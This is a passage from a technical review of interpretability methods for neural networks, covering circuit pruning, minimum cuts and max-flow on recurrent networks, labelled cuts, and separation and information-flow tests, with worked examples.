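*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) also used transformers and changed them before testing. The method repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked connections and trains a small add-on to restore the original output through the remaining connections. The results therefore describe the adapted models, although these models gave the same answer as the originals in a median of 96.5% of test cases.

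Senthil Kumar applied the method to four behaviours in eight models, with three runs of each combination. The final sets ranged from 3 to 1,976 connections. In each run, Senthil Kumar removed the whole set from the otherwise intact network and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random connections. He also removed each connection in the set alone and counted those whose removal lowered accuracy by at least five points.

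| Behaviour | Intact accuracy | Chosen set cut | Random set cut | Connections that matter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives an object | 99% | 52% | 98% | 15% |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 74% | 22% | 62% | 4% |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 100% | 0% | 96% | 12% |
| Completing a description of computer code | 100% | 0% | 97% | 3% |

For verb agreement, random cuts lower performance by 12 points, so only 40 of the 52 points lost under the chosen cut are specific to the chosen set. The last column shows that a behaviour can depend on a set of connections even if most of them seem dispensable when cut one at a time, so joint effects need their own tests. In sets of eight connections or fewer, every connection typically mattered when cut alone.

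Another test controlled for position in the network. With only the chosen connections active, Senthil Kumar replaced each attention head that fed the output with a different head from the same layer. Attention heads move information between words. Accuracy fell by a median of 62 points, to chance or below in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. Adding a random connection made no difference, so the loss came from using the wrong heads.

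### Several sizes, other tasks and predicted failures

Comparing cuts of only one size can miss a real difference. In the recurrent networks that Senthil and Chaudhuri pruned, removing the weakest 80% of weights was about as bad as removing a random 80%, because both left performance at or near chance. At 60%, performance differed greatly between the two methods. Cutting in steps and comparing performance at every step avoids this problem. Small cuts are the most informative when random cuts do this much damage.

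Some connections are essential to everything a network does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this using six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing the components chosen for that task did more harm than removing a random set of the same number and type. But removing the components chosen for *other* tasks did nearly as much harm. With one ranking method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other five sets did on average. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. In one model, the same 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks. When the experimenters chose individual neurons instead, the difference grew to between 27 and 29 points. Many recurrent networks learn only one task, but experimenters can make a similar comparison between different kinds of trial. In Hawes and Nolan's track-running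 network, cutting the connections chosen for position tracking should do less harm on trials where a cue marks the reward zone.

Another useful comparison is a set of connections, named in advance, whose removal should change nothing. In the three-unit network, 3→1 is such a set on single-pulse trials. Aamir and Bin Adil included a similar control when they removed a pattern of activity linked to giving up correct answers. In a model where the pattern had comfortably passed their checks, removing it lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%. In a smaller model, where the pattern had failed the checks, the rate fell by 2.1 points. They treat this as no effect, but the 95% interval ran from −5.9 to +2.1 points, so it doesn't exclude a drop as large as the first model's 4.8 points. A control should be precise enough to rule out the effect of interest, and ideally it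 should come from the same network.

### Separate trials and separate networks

Choosing connections and testing them on the same trials favours connections that look important by chance. Suppose none of the 262,144 recurrent weights in a network matters alone, accuracy is 90%, and the experimenter tests each cut on its own random sample of 100 trials. Accuracy will vary by about 3 points from sample to sample, so the worst-looking cut will seem to lower accuracy by more than 10 points, a drop that would disappear on new trials.

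*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used 1,000 examples per task to choose components and 200 others to measure the harm. Senthil Kumar kept three groups of examples apart: 2,000 for ranking connections and training, 2,000 for deciding whether to accept each cut, and 1,000 that stayed unused until the end. The third group was necessary because the runs used the second group a median of 32 times each and could have overfitted to it. On the third group, 91 of the 96 final sets still met the accuracy standard, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.9 points.

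Testing a network on new trials or with more random cuts does not show whether a result holds in another network. Repeated runs on the same model and data are also not fully independent evidence, so Senthil Kumar based the statistical tests on the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. For the main comparison of circuit sizes, this gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Counting all 96 runs as independent would have given about 10⁻²⁹.

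## How does a minimum cut choose which connections to sever?

An experimenter can use a minimum cut to choose a set of connections, then test that set against matched random cuts. The experimenter names a source, such as the unit that receives a cue, and a target, such as the output unit, and gives every connection a capacity, which is the penalty for cutting it. The calculation then uses the network's wiring to find the set of connections that separates the source from the target at the lowest total penalty.

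As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed a minimum cut on the weights of a trained recurrent network and then tested it with lesions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) combined graph cuts with lesions, but it used feed-forward networks and normalised cuts, which divide a whole network into groups. The case for using minimum cuts on recurrent networks therefore rests on graph theory and on experiments with other systems.

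### Maximum flow and minimum cut

The usual way to find a minimum cut is to treat each connection as a pipe whose capacity is the most it can carry. A flow assigns each connection an amount between zero and its capacity, and every unit except the source and the target must pass on exactly as much as it receives. The value of the flow, $|f|$, is the net amount leaving the source.

A cut divides the units into a group $S$, which contains the source, and a group $T$, which contains the target. Its cost is the total capacity of the connections from $S$ to $T$. Connections running back from $T$ to $S$ cost nothing. Since all flow has to cross from $S$ to $T$, no flow can exceed the cost of any cut. The max-flow min-cut theorem says that the largest flow equals the cost of the cheapest cut:

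$$\max_{f} |f| \;=\; \min_{(S,T)} \sum_{u \in S,\; v \in T} c(u,v)$$

Here $c(u,v)$ is the capacity of the connection from $u$ to $v$. The flow is used only to find the cut and does not describe the network's signals. A unit sends its full activity along every outgoing connection, whereas a flow has to be divided among them.

Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published the augmenting-path algorithm in 1956. It starts with no flow and looks for a path from source to target with spare capacity on every connection. It sends as much flow along that path as the connection with the least spare capacity allows, then repeats until no such path remains. A path may run backwards along a connection that already carries flow, which cancels some of that flow and reroutes it. Without this step, a poor early choice of path could prevent a larger total flow.

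When the algorithm stops, let $S$ be all the units that the source can still reach through spare capacity. Every connection from $S$ to $T$ must be full, because otherwise the source could reach the unit it leads to. Every connection from $T$ to $S$ must be empty, because otherwise the algorithm could cancel its flow and reach the unit it starts from. The flow therefore equals the total capacity of the connections from $S$ to $T$, and no cut can have a smaller total. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, set out this proof before applying minimum cuts to image models. The algorithm always finishes when capacities are whole numbers, and improved versions finish in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

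### A worked example

Take a network with a source s, a target t and four units between them:

| Connection | s→a | s→b | a→c | b→c | b→d | c→a | c→t | d→t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The path s→a→c→t can carry 2, which fills a→c. The path s→b→c→t can carry 1, which fills b→c, and s→b→d→t can carry 2, which fills b→d, for a total flow of 5. The source could send 3 more to a and 1 more to b, but neither unit could pass it on, so the algorithm stops with s, a and b on the source side. The connections that cross to the other side, a→c, b→c and b→d, form the minimum cut. Their total capacity is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, compared with 9 for the two input connections and 10 for the two output connections.

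The feedback connection c→a runs from the target side to the source side, so it is not in the cut. It would stay out for any positive capacities. A route that uses c→a has to pass through c twice, and it could have gone straight to t the first time. Any set that blocks the direct routes therefore blocks the longer ones too, so adding c→a would only increase the cut's total capacity.

A minimum cut also excludes self-connections, because both ends are the same unit and so lie on the same side. In the three-unit network, whose memory depends on 2→2, the minimum cut from unit 1 to unit 3 is either 1→2 or 2→3. A minimum cut on the folded graph can therefore miss the connections that make a network recurrent.

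### What changes when time matters

Suppose every connection in the worked example has a weight of 1, each unit adds up its inputs, and the capacities represent only the penalty for cutting each connection. A cue of size 1 at s takes three steps to reach t by the direct routes. Units a and c then pass the signal back and forth, so it reaches t again at steps 5, 7 and so on. The two five-step routes, s→a→c→a→c→t and s→b→c→a→c→t, both use c→a.

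| Connections cut | Cost | Output at step 3 | Output at step 5 | Output at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| a→c, b→c and b→d | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c→a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a→c | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a→c between steps 3 and 4 only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting c→a alone removes the five-step memory but leaves the immediate response intact. The minimum cut removes both, so testing only the minimum cut would not show which connection the memory specifically depends on.

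The unrolled graph lets us find the minimum cut between just the cue at step 0 and the output at step 5. This cut severs only the copy of a→c between steps 3 and 4, and has a capacity of 2. But no lasting change to a weight can make this cut, because setting the weight of a→c to zero also deletes the copy between steps 1 and 2, which lowers the immediate response from 3 to 2.

The minimum cut is c→a only if we specify what should survive as well as what should fail. Every other connection lies on a three-step route. If we protect those connections by giving them infinite capacity, cutting c→a is the only way to separate the cue from the step-5 output with a finite total capacity, which is 3.

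### Shared weights and labelled cuts

To represent a lasting cut, a cut of the unrolled graph should treat all copies of a weight as one item. Graph theorists do this by giving all copies of a weight, such as a→c, the same label. Removing the label deletes every copy but adds to the cut's total only once. The aim is to find the set of labels with the smallest total whose removal separates source from target.

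This small change makes the problem much harder. According to *A tight quasi-polynomial bound for Global Label Min-Cut* (2022), the source-to-target version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in practical time. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) cites proofs of this result that use two standard hard problems, Hitting Set and MAX 3SAT.

Many fast methods for finding cuts rely on a property called submodularity, which can fail when links share a label. In an ordinary graph, submodularity means that the cuts separating two overlapping groups from the rest have a total size at least as large as the cuts separating their overlap and their union. *Hedgegraph Polymatroids* (Chandrasekaran, Chekuri and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-point counterexample for labelled links, where the size of a cut is the number of labels it breaks. One label covers the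 links A–B and C–D, and another covers A–C and B–D. Separating A and B from C and D breaks only the second label, and separating A and C from B and D breaks only the first, so these two cuts have a total size of 2. The groups {A, B} and {A, C} overlap in A alone, and their union is {A, B, C}. Separating A from the rest breaks both labels, and so does separating {A, B, C} from D, so these two cuts have a total size of 4.

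*Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) gives an approximation algorithm that lets each label have its own weight, which a network with unequal capacities requires. The algorithm finds a cut whose total label weight is at most about $n^{2/3}$ times the minimum, up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the number of points in the graph. For 512 units over 50 steps, $n$ is 25,600 and $n^{2/3}$ is about 870, so the guarantee is very loose.

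A simpler method does better on this kind of graph. It computes an ordinary minimum cut of the unrolled graph, then deletes every weight that has at least one copy in the cut. Over 50 steps, each weight has 49 copies. The best labelled cut counts each weight once, so counting every copy separately would multiply its capacity by 49. The ordinary minimum cut cannot exceed that total, so the deleted weights have at most 49 times the optimal capacity, and often much less. In the worked example, this method deletes a→c, which has a capacity of 2, the smallest possible for a labelled cut for the step-5 output. The deletion still damages the immediate response, because the calculation has no constraint protecting it.

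The problem is hard only when timing matters. If the cue should never reach the output at any step, labels are unnecessary, and a minimum cut of the folded graph gives the exact answer because removing those connections blocks routes of every length. It is also a minimum cut for a trial of limited length, provided the trial is long enough for a signal to travel every route that visits no unit twice.

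### Cutting only the fast routes

Gima (2026), in *Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates*, defines a length-bounded cut as the smallest set of connections whose removal leaves no path of at most $k$ connections from source to target. In a recurrent network, such a cut would stop the output from responding to a cue within $k$ steps, but longer paths could remain.

This problem is hard too. *Length-Bounded Cuts* (2019) reports that it is NP-hard even when $k$ is 4, although the matching flow problem, which sends as much as possible along short paths, can be solved in polynomial time. The two problems differ in difficulty because the max-flow min-cut theorem fails once paths have a length limit, as Jiří Adámek and Václav Koubek showed in 1971 (cited in *How quickly can you pack short paths?*, 2024). As a result, the largest flow can no longer be used to prove that a cut is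 minimum. *On Polynomial-Time Combinatorial Algorithms for Maximum L-Bounded Flow* (2019) cites a proof that even getting within a factor of 1.377 of the optimal cut is NP-hard for limits of four or more.

Gima gives an efficient method for graphs that resemble trees, when the limit is only slightly longer than the shortest path. This is unlikely to help with a densely connected recurrent network, because its graph is very unlike a tree.

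A length-bounded cut also removes fast routes and may leave slow ones, which is the opposite of what an experimenter looking for the basis of a memory wants. In the worked example, blocking all routes of up to three steps gives the original minimum cut again, which still does not include c→a.

### What should each connection cost?

A minimum cut severs the set of connections with the lowest total capacity that separates the source from the target. Giving important connections high capacities therefore leaves them out of the cut where possible, and the cut may contain none of the connections that matter most on their own. To find the smallest possible set, give every connection the same capacity. If the goal is instead to disturb the network as little as possible, each connection's capacity should estimate how much deleting it disturbs the network.

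The simplest estimate of a connection's importance is the size of its weight, $|W_{ij}|$. In image-recognition networks, *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016) found that deleting the largest weights first was roughly the most harmful order and deleting the smallest first roughly the least, but size alone could not explain every case. In trained recurrent networks, Senthil and Chaudhuri found that pruning with scores based on noisy fluctuations in the network preserved substantially more function than pruning by weight size. The noise-based method also chose which connections to keep at random, with probabilities set by the scores, and strengthened those it kept. Pruning by weight size improved greatly when they added the same two steps, so better scores explain only part of the advantage.

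A second estimate multiplies the weight by the sending unit's average activity, as Dhiman did. A weight of 2 from a unit with an average activity of 0.1 delivers 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 from a unit with an average activity of 1 delivers 0.5. Cutting the first connection therefore adds less than half as much as cutting the second to the total that the minimum cut minimises, whereas by weight alone it would add four times as much. A steady signal can still score highly when it carries no information about the trial to the receiving unit.

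The third option is to measure influence on the behaviour. The direct way is to cut each connection alone and record the change in the behaviour score, which takes a separate experiment for every connection. A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. If $B$ is a smooth behaviour score, such as the probability of the correct answer, and $a_i(t)$ is unit $i$'s total input, then

$$c_{ij} = \Big|\sum_t \frac{\partial B}{\partial a_i(t)}\, W_{ij}\, h_j(t-1)\Big|$$

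The product $W_{ij}h_j(t-1)$ is the signal that the cut would remove at step $t$, and the derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that signal. The sum covers all steps because every step uses the same weight.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, compared three ways to set capacities in transformers that classify reviews and news articles. They based the capacities on attention weights, on the gradients of those weights, or on the product of the two, then calculated maximum flows from the output back to the input words. To test each version, they masked the words with the most flow and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

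| Average fall in probability | Attention weights | Gradients | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.427 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.313 | 0.491 | 0.498 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.429 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.439 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

The product did best of the three on every dataset, which supports combining the size of a signal with its effect on the output. The evidence is indirect, though, because the test ranked words by flow and did not involve cutting any connections.

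Measured influence has a weakness that the other two estimates lack. If two connections can each do the same job, both get a capacity of zero, so the minimum cut can include both without increasing its total capacity, even though cutting both might severely damage the behaviour. A minimum cut adds up capacities as if each deletion did its harm independently, which is rarely true in a network with loops.

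### Why dense networks give trivial cuts

In a fully connected network, the minimum cut usually isolates the source or the target. If each of $n$ units connects to every other with equal capacity, a cut that leaves $k$ units on the source side severs $k(n-k)$ connections. With 512 units, isolating the source severs 511 connections, keeping one more unit on the source side severs 1,020, and splitting the network in half severs 65,536. For the even split to be the minimum cut, the connections between the halves would need, on average, less than 1/128 the capacity of the connections leaving the source.

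An experimenter learns only that the network needs its input if the cut is at the source. Giving the input and output connections infinite capacity protects them from being cut. In the worked example, if every capacity is 1, five cuts tie for the minimum, each with a total capacity of 2. They include cutting the two input connections and cutting the two output connections. Protecting those four connections leaves a single minimum cut, which is again a→c, b→c and b→d.

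Protection works here because s and t connect to different units. If the input feeds every unit and the output reads from every unit, each unit forms a two-step route from input to output with both steps protected, so no cut can separate input from output without severing a protected connection. Even with separate input and output units, a dense network tends to give a nearly trivial answer. Suppose the input feeds 50 of the 512 units, the output reads from another 50, and all capacities within the network are equal. The minimum cut then isolates one of those groups of 50 by severing 50 × 462 = 23,100 connections. An informative cut requires a bottleneck, such as sparse wiring between two groups of units. Deleting weak connections before the calculation can create one, but the signal can still travel through those connections in the real network.

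The closest published calculation to a minimum cut on a recurrent network comes from control theory and uses the same kind of protection. In *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for the Minimal Input/Output Node Cardinality Disturbance Decoupling Problem*, Lebon, de Vlas and colleagues (2026) consider a linear system in which disturbances enter at some units and must never affect certain others. A controller measures some units and acts on others so that its feedback cancels the signals between them, which has the same effect as deleting the connections. They aim to measure and control as few units as possible.

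To find these units, Lebon and colleagues replace each connection from $i$ to $j$ with two parallel routes, one containing a link that represents measuring $i$ and the other a link that represents controlling $j$. Both links have a capacity of 1, and everything else has infinite capacity. Blocking both routes therefore means choosing both $i$ and $j$, and a standard minimum cut finds the best choice in polynomial time. Their example has ten units, of which three are disturbed and three are to be shielded. The best solution uses four units in the middle of the network, while an ordinary minimum cut of the connections falls next to either the disturbed units or the shielded ones and uses five.

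Lebon and colleagues also point out that the minimum cut is often not unique. An experimenter can check this by finding every unit that the source can still reach through spare capacity, and every unit that can still reach the target the same way. If the two groups together include every unit, as they do in the worked example, there is only one minimum cut. Otherwise several cuts tie, and the experimenter needs another reason to choose which one to lesion. Exact ties are unlikely when capacities are calculated from trained weights, but near-ties may well occur. The experimenter can check for them by changing the capacities slightly and seeing whether the same cut comes out.

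### What the cut guarantees

After a minimum cut of the folded graph, the source can no longer affect the target. To see why, write $h_S$ and $h_T$ for the states of the two groups of units. The target side updates by

$$h_T(t) = f\big(W_{TT}\,h_T(t-1) + W_{TS}\,h_S(t-1) + U_T\,x_t\big)$$

where $W_{TS}$ holds the weights from the source side to the target side. The cut sets all of $W_{TS}$ to zero. From then on, the target side depends only on its own earlier state and its own inputs, so two trials that differ only on the source side produce identical activity there. This holds for any $f$ that acts on each unit separately, and also if the experimenter replaces the severed signals with constants.

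The guarantee covers only routes in the graph. It fails if the cue also reaches the target side through $U_T$, or if the network divides each unit's activity by the total across all units. It can also fail when the network controls its own surroundings, because its actions can change its next input.

A path can exist without carrying any influence. The effects of two routes with opposite signs may cancel, or a ReLU unit along the path may output zero throughout the task. A minimum cut must block these paths too, although a measure of information flow might show that they carry nothing.

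A minimum cut finds a bottleneck between two places in the network, but the connections in that bottleneck don't necessarily carry out the computation. They may only carry signals to or from the place where it happens, as 1→2 and 2→3 do in the three-unit network.

The minimum cut is the set of connections with the lowest total capacity whose removal separates source from target, but a behaviour can fail without full separation. If the network in the worked example has to reach an output of 3 at step 3, cutting b→c alone makes it fail by lowering the output to 2. That connection has a capacity of 1, compared with a total of 5 for the minimum cut. Finding the smallest set that stops a behaviour, sometimes called a blocking set, takes a different kind of search.

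### Stopping a simulated seizure with six cuts

The gap between separating parts of a network and making its behaviour fail can be large, as a study of simulated brains shows. In *Controlling seizure propagation in large-scale brain networks*, Olmi, Petkoski and colleagues (2018) modelled the brains of 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Each model had 88 regions, with connection strengths taken from that patient's brain scans, and a seizure started in the area doctors had identified as its origin. The researchers then looked for the fewest links they had to cut to stop the seizure from spreading.

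Olmi and colleagues' most successful method used the leading eigenvector of the Jacobian, which gives the pattern in which a small disturbance grows fastest. The largest entry in that pattern corresponded to the seizure zone, and the next largest to the regions it would recruit first. They cut the link to the most vulnerable region, recalculated the pattern, and repeated.

In one patient, whose seizures began in the left lateral occipital cortex, six cuts stopped the seizure zone from recruiting other regions, although the zone itself stayed active.

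| How the links were chosen | Links cut to stop the spread |
|---|---|
| Stability analysis | 6 |
| Strongest links leaving the seizure zone and the regions it recruits | 22 |
| Random links leaving the seizure zone | 51 |
| All links leaving the seizure zone | 61 |

A minimum cut between the seizure zone and all the other regions would have to sever all 61 links, because each leads directly to one of those regions. The stability analysis needed six cuts because the seizure spreads only if it pushes another region past a threshold, so weak links can remain. Fewer than six might be enough, since the method ranks links instead of comparing every possible set. When Olmi and colleagues moved the seizure's starting point to each of the other regions in this patient's model, they never needed more than 15 cuts.

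The advantage depended on using the patient's own wiring. On a network averaged over all 15 patients, the stability analysis needed 66 cuts, almost as many as the 71 needed to remove every outgoing link. Strength alone was also a fairly good guide in simple cases, because when the seizure started in a single region, the analysis always picked the strongest links leaving it.

For a trained recurrent network, the equivalent approach would be to cut the connections through which a cue's effect grows fastest and stop as soon as the behaviour fails. This should work best when the behaviour depends on a threshold. A network that adds up small signals could be sensitive to the weak connections the method leaves in place.

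### Minimum cuts in unlearning

Minimum cuts also appear in research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget a concept without damaging its other knowledge. Benitez Pereira and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, forget one concept at a time and measured how much worse its images of other concepts became, an effect they call interference.

They then drew a graph in which each point is a concept, such as a famous person, and each arrow's capacity is the measured harm that forgetting one concept does to another. A minimum cut separates the forgotten concept from one that should survive. They suggest that taking extra care to preserve the concepts at the cut might protect the concept beyond it.

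In the main example from Benitez Pereira and colleagues, forgetting the tennis player Kim Clijsters slightly harmed images of the politician John Ashcroft. After they kept only the strongest 10% of arrows, no arrow directly joined Clijsters and Ashcroft. The minimum cut contained three arrows, which led to the tennis player David Nalbandian, the singer Natalie Maines and the racing driver Michael Schumacher. The researchers found no clear pattern in cuts like this one, and they did not test whether preserving images of these three people would protect those of Ashcroft.

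There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The measured harm to Ashcroft is the total effect of forgetting Clijsters by any route, so two arrows in a row don't necessarily mean that harm passes through the person in the middle. The graph also leaves out the weak direct arrow, so the guarantee that no path remains covers only the strongest tenth of the measured effects. And a software mistake gave the images of people from before and after forgetting different random seeds, which adds noise to every capacity. In a recurrent network, by contrast, each arrow is a real weight that an experimenter can set to zero.

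## How can one test that a cut blocks the intended influence?

A minimum cut stops the source from affecting the target only if the graph contains every route between them and the experimenter removes the right weights. A separation test checks directly whether the source still affects the target. Before and after the cut, the experimenter runs two trials that differ only in the source and looks for any difference at the target.

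### Running the test

The two trials have to match in everything, including their random noise, except the source. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that makes this possible. The simulator represents a trained agent and its surroundings as functions of the previous state and a random seed, so the same seed always reproduces the same trial. The experimenter can rewind to any step, change one thing and run the trial forward again.

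For a recurrent network, the test has four steps:

1. Save the initial state, the noise at every step and all inputs except the source. Saving the noise itself is safer than reusing the seed, because a changed trial may draw a different number of random values.
2. Run the intact network twice with these saved values, once with a cue of 0 and once with a cue of 1.
3. Subtract one run's target activity from the other's at every step. If the difference is always zero, the test can't show anything about the cut, because the source had no effect to begin with.
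4. Make the cut and repeat both runs with the same saved values.

In the previous section's worked example, the output is zero without a cue, so the difference equals the output after a cue of 1. The minimum cut makes this difference zero at every step, while cutting only c→a leaves it nonzero at step 3.

After a complete cut, the difference should be zero apart from rounding error. Anything larger suggests a route that the cut missed or a mistake, such as reading the weight matrix in the wrong direction. A zero on a few trials is weaker evidence, because a ReLU unit that is silent on those trials may pass the signal on others. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with other source values, initial states and noise.

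### When influence, dependence and behaviour disagree

A separation test measures influence, which is different from statistical dependence and from success at the task. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) gives an example where they differ. The message M and the mask Z are independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One connection carries M XOR Z, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Another carries Z. The output unit applies XOR to the two signals and recovers M.

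| M | Z | First connection (M XOR Z) | Second connection (Z) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The values on both connections determine M exactly, but neither value alone gives any information about M. When the first connection carries a 1, for example, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Now cut each connection in turn, replacing its signal with zero:

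| Connection cut | Path from M to output? | Does flipping M change the output when Z is fixed? | Does the output depend statistically on M? | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Second (Z) | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| First (M XOR Z) | No | No | No | 50% |

Both cuts reduce the behaviour to chance and make the output statistically independent of M, but only cutting the first connection stops M from influencing the output. The separation test detects the difference because it holds Z fixed. If Z varied freely, M's influence would average out. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use the same XOR arrangement to show that a causal arrow can have an average effect of zero.

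Two variables can also be statistically dependent without one influencing the other. Déletang and colleagues tested recurrent agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end. One agent was trained in mazes where the floor was always sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. In such mazes, the agent went left with an estimated probability of 0.996 when the reward was on the left. When the experimenters chose the reward's position independently of the floor, the probability fell to 0.536, because the agent had been following the floor.

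When two inputs to a network always have the same value, cutting every route from one of them may leave the behaviour intact and the output perfectly correlated with that input. Changing only the disconnected input would show that it has no influence on the output.

### Reading independence from a causal graph

The rule called d-separation predicts from a causal graph which variables must be statistically independent once we know the values of certain others. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, state it in terms of trails, which are routes between two variables that may follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every trail between them. It blocks a trail in either of two cases:

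- The trail passes through a known variable at which two arrows do not meet head to head.
- Two arrows on the trail meet head to head at an unknown variable, and none of that variable's descendants is known.

In a chain x→y→z, knowing y blocks the trail between x and z. In x→y←z, the trail is blocked until we learn y. The masked bit, M XOR Z, has this second structure, with arrows into it from both M and Z. M and Z are independent, but if we know M XOR Z, learning Z reveals M.

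Geiger and colleagues explain that the rule finds exactly the independences that hold for all probability distributions that fit the graph. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of arrows to find every variable separated from a given one.

These results assume a graph without loops. Judea Pearl and Rina Dechter argued in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (1996) that the d-separation rule also works for discrete variables in graphs with loops. Radford Neal gave a counterexample in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) describes the search for alternative rules as an active area of research.

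Unrolling a recurrent network avoids the problem, because every arrow then runs forward in time. It also makes clear which time step a claim is about. In the three-unit network, unit 1 at step 1 affects unit 3 at step 3 only through unit 2 at step 2. Knowing unit 2's activity at step 2 blocks that trail, but knowing it at step 3 does not. The folded graph has a single dot for unit 2, so it can't show the difference.

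The rule can still miss independences in a trained network, because the inputs to a unit without noise completely determine its activity. In the worked example, c and d both receive a signal from b, so d-separation leaves them connected even when we know the cue. But the cue fixes b's activity, so learning c's activity gives us no more information about d. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes an extended rule that also blocks a trail when the known variables determine a variable on it.

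### Finding a small separating set

An experimenter may want the fewest variables that separate a source from a target, for example to decide which units to record. Acid and de Campos (2013), in *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks*, turn this into an ordinary graph problem. They keep only the source, the target and their ancestors, and join any two variables that share a child, because knowing the child's value makes its parents dependent. They then ignore the direction of the arrows and find the smallest set of variables whose removal disconnects the source from the target.

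In the worked example, the smallest sets for the cue at step 0 and the output at step 3 contain two variables, such as a and b at step 1 or c and d at step 2. *Structural Dimension Reduction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a short method for finding the set closest to the source. It takes the source's neighbours in the joined graph and keeps those that the target can reach without passing through another neighbour. The cue's neighbours are a and b at step 1, and c at step 0, which is a neighbour because it shares the child a with the cue. The output can reach c at step 0 only through a, so the method drops c and returns a and b.

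*Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) describes such a set as the boundary of one group of variables in the direction of another. The experimenter can check that the set contains nothing unnecessary by leaving out one variable at a time. According to *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018), if every omission breaks the separation, no smaller part of the set would work.

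### Conditioning, fixing and cutting

Knowing a unit's activity, setting that activity and cutting one of the unit's connections are three different things. In the worked example, unit b sends signals to both c and d, and the intact network outputs 3 at step 3 after a cue of 1.

| Operation | What happens | Output at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on b = 0 | We select trials in which b was already 0, which are the trials without a cue | 0 |
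| Fix b at 0 | We present the cue but hold b at 0, so both c and d lose its signal | 1 |
| Cut b→c | We present the cue and only c loses b's signal | 2 |

Conditioning changes which trials we look at without changing the network. It can even create a dependence between independent variables, as conditioning on M XOR Z can do for M and Z. Holding a unit at a fixed value or silencing it affects all its connections at once, so only a cut tests a single connection.

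Janzing and colleagues define the strength of an arrow as how much the joint distribution of all the variables changes when the arrow is cut and its signal is replaced by resampling. By this measure, the arrow from M to M XOR Z has a strength of 1 bit, even though the two variables are independent.

### Tracking information about a message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover wanted to follow a message through a network using recordings alone. Their definition uses conditional mutual information, $I(M;X \mid Y)$, which measures in bits how much X reveals about M when we already know Y. It applies to the unrolled graph. Information about M flows on a connection $E_t$, which carries the signal $X(E_t)$ at step $t$, if

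$$I\big(M;\,X(E_t)\mid X(\mathcal{E}'_t)\big) > 0$$

for at least one set $\mathcal{E}'_t$ of other connections at the same step. The set may be empty. In the masked-bit example, M XOR Z gives 0 bits about M by itself but 1 bit once we know Z, so information flows on that connection.

Always conditioning on *all* the other connections would not work. If a third connection carried a second copy of M XOR Z, neither copy would add information once the other was known, so neither would count as carrying flow under the definition.

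The definition also counts the connection that carries Z, even though Z is independent of M. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this because Z and M XOR Z look alike in recordings. Each is a random bit that reveals M only in combination with the other. A separation test can distinguish them, because flipping M while holding Z fixed changes only M XOR Z.

They prove that if the output depends on M, at least one unbroken path runs from the input to the output with information about M flowing on every connection. To prove this, they suppose there is no such path and cut the network in two. The source side contains the input units and every unit that can be reached from them through connections carrying information about M. The target side contains all the other units, including the output. No connection from the source side to the target side then carries information about M. The earliest units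 on the target side therefore receive nothing that depends on M, and neither do the units that follow them, so the output cannot depend on M.

If the connections in a cut carry no information about M, the output is independent of M. But the max-flow min-cut theorem does not apply to information flow, because units can copy or discard information. Checking whether a connection carries information about M also takes a lot of computation. A recurrent unit sends the same activity along all its connections, so a network of 512 units has $2^{511}$ sets of other units to condition on.

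### Do information flows predict the effect of a cut?

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues compared these flows with the effects of cuts in small feed-forward networks. For each unit, they estimated the largest conditional mutual information over all sets of other units in its layer. They scored each outgoing connection by multiplying this amount by the size of its weight.

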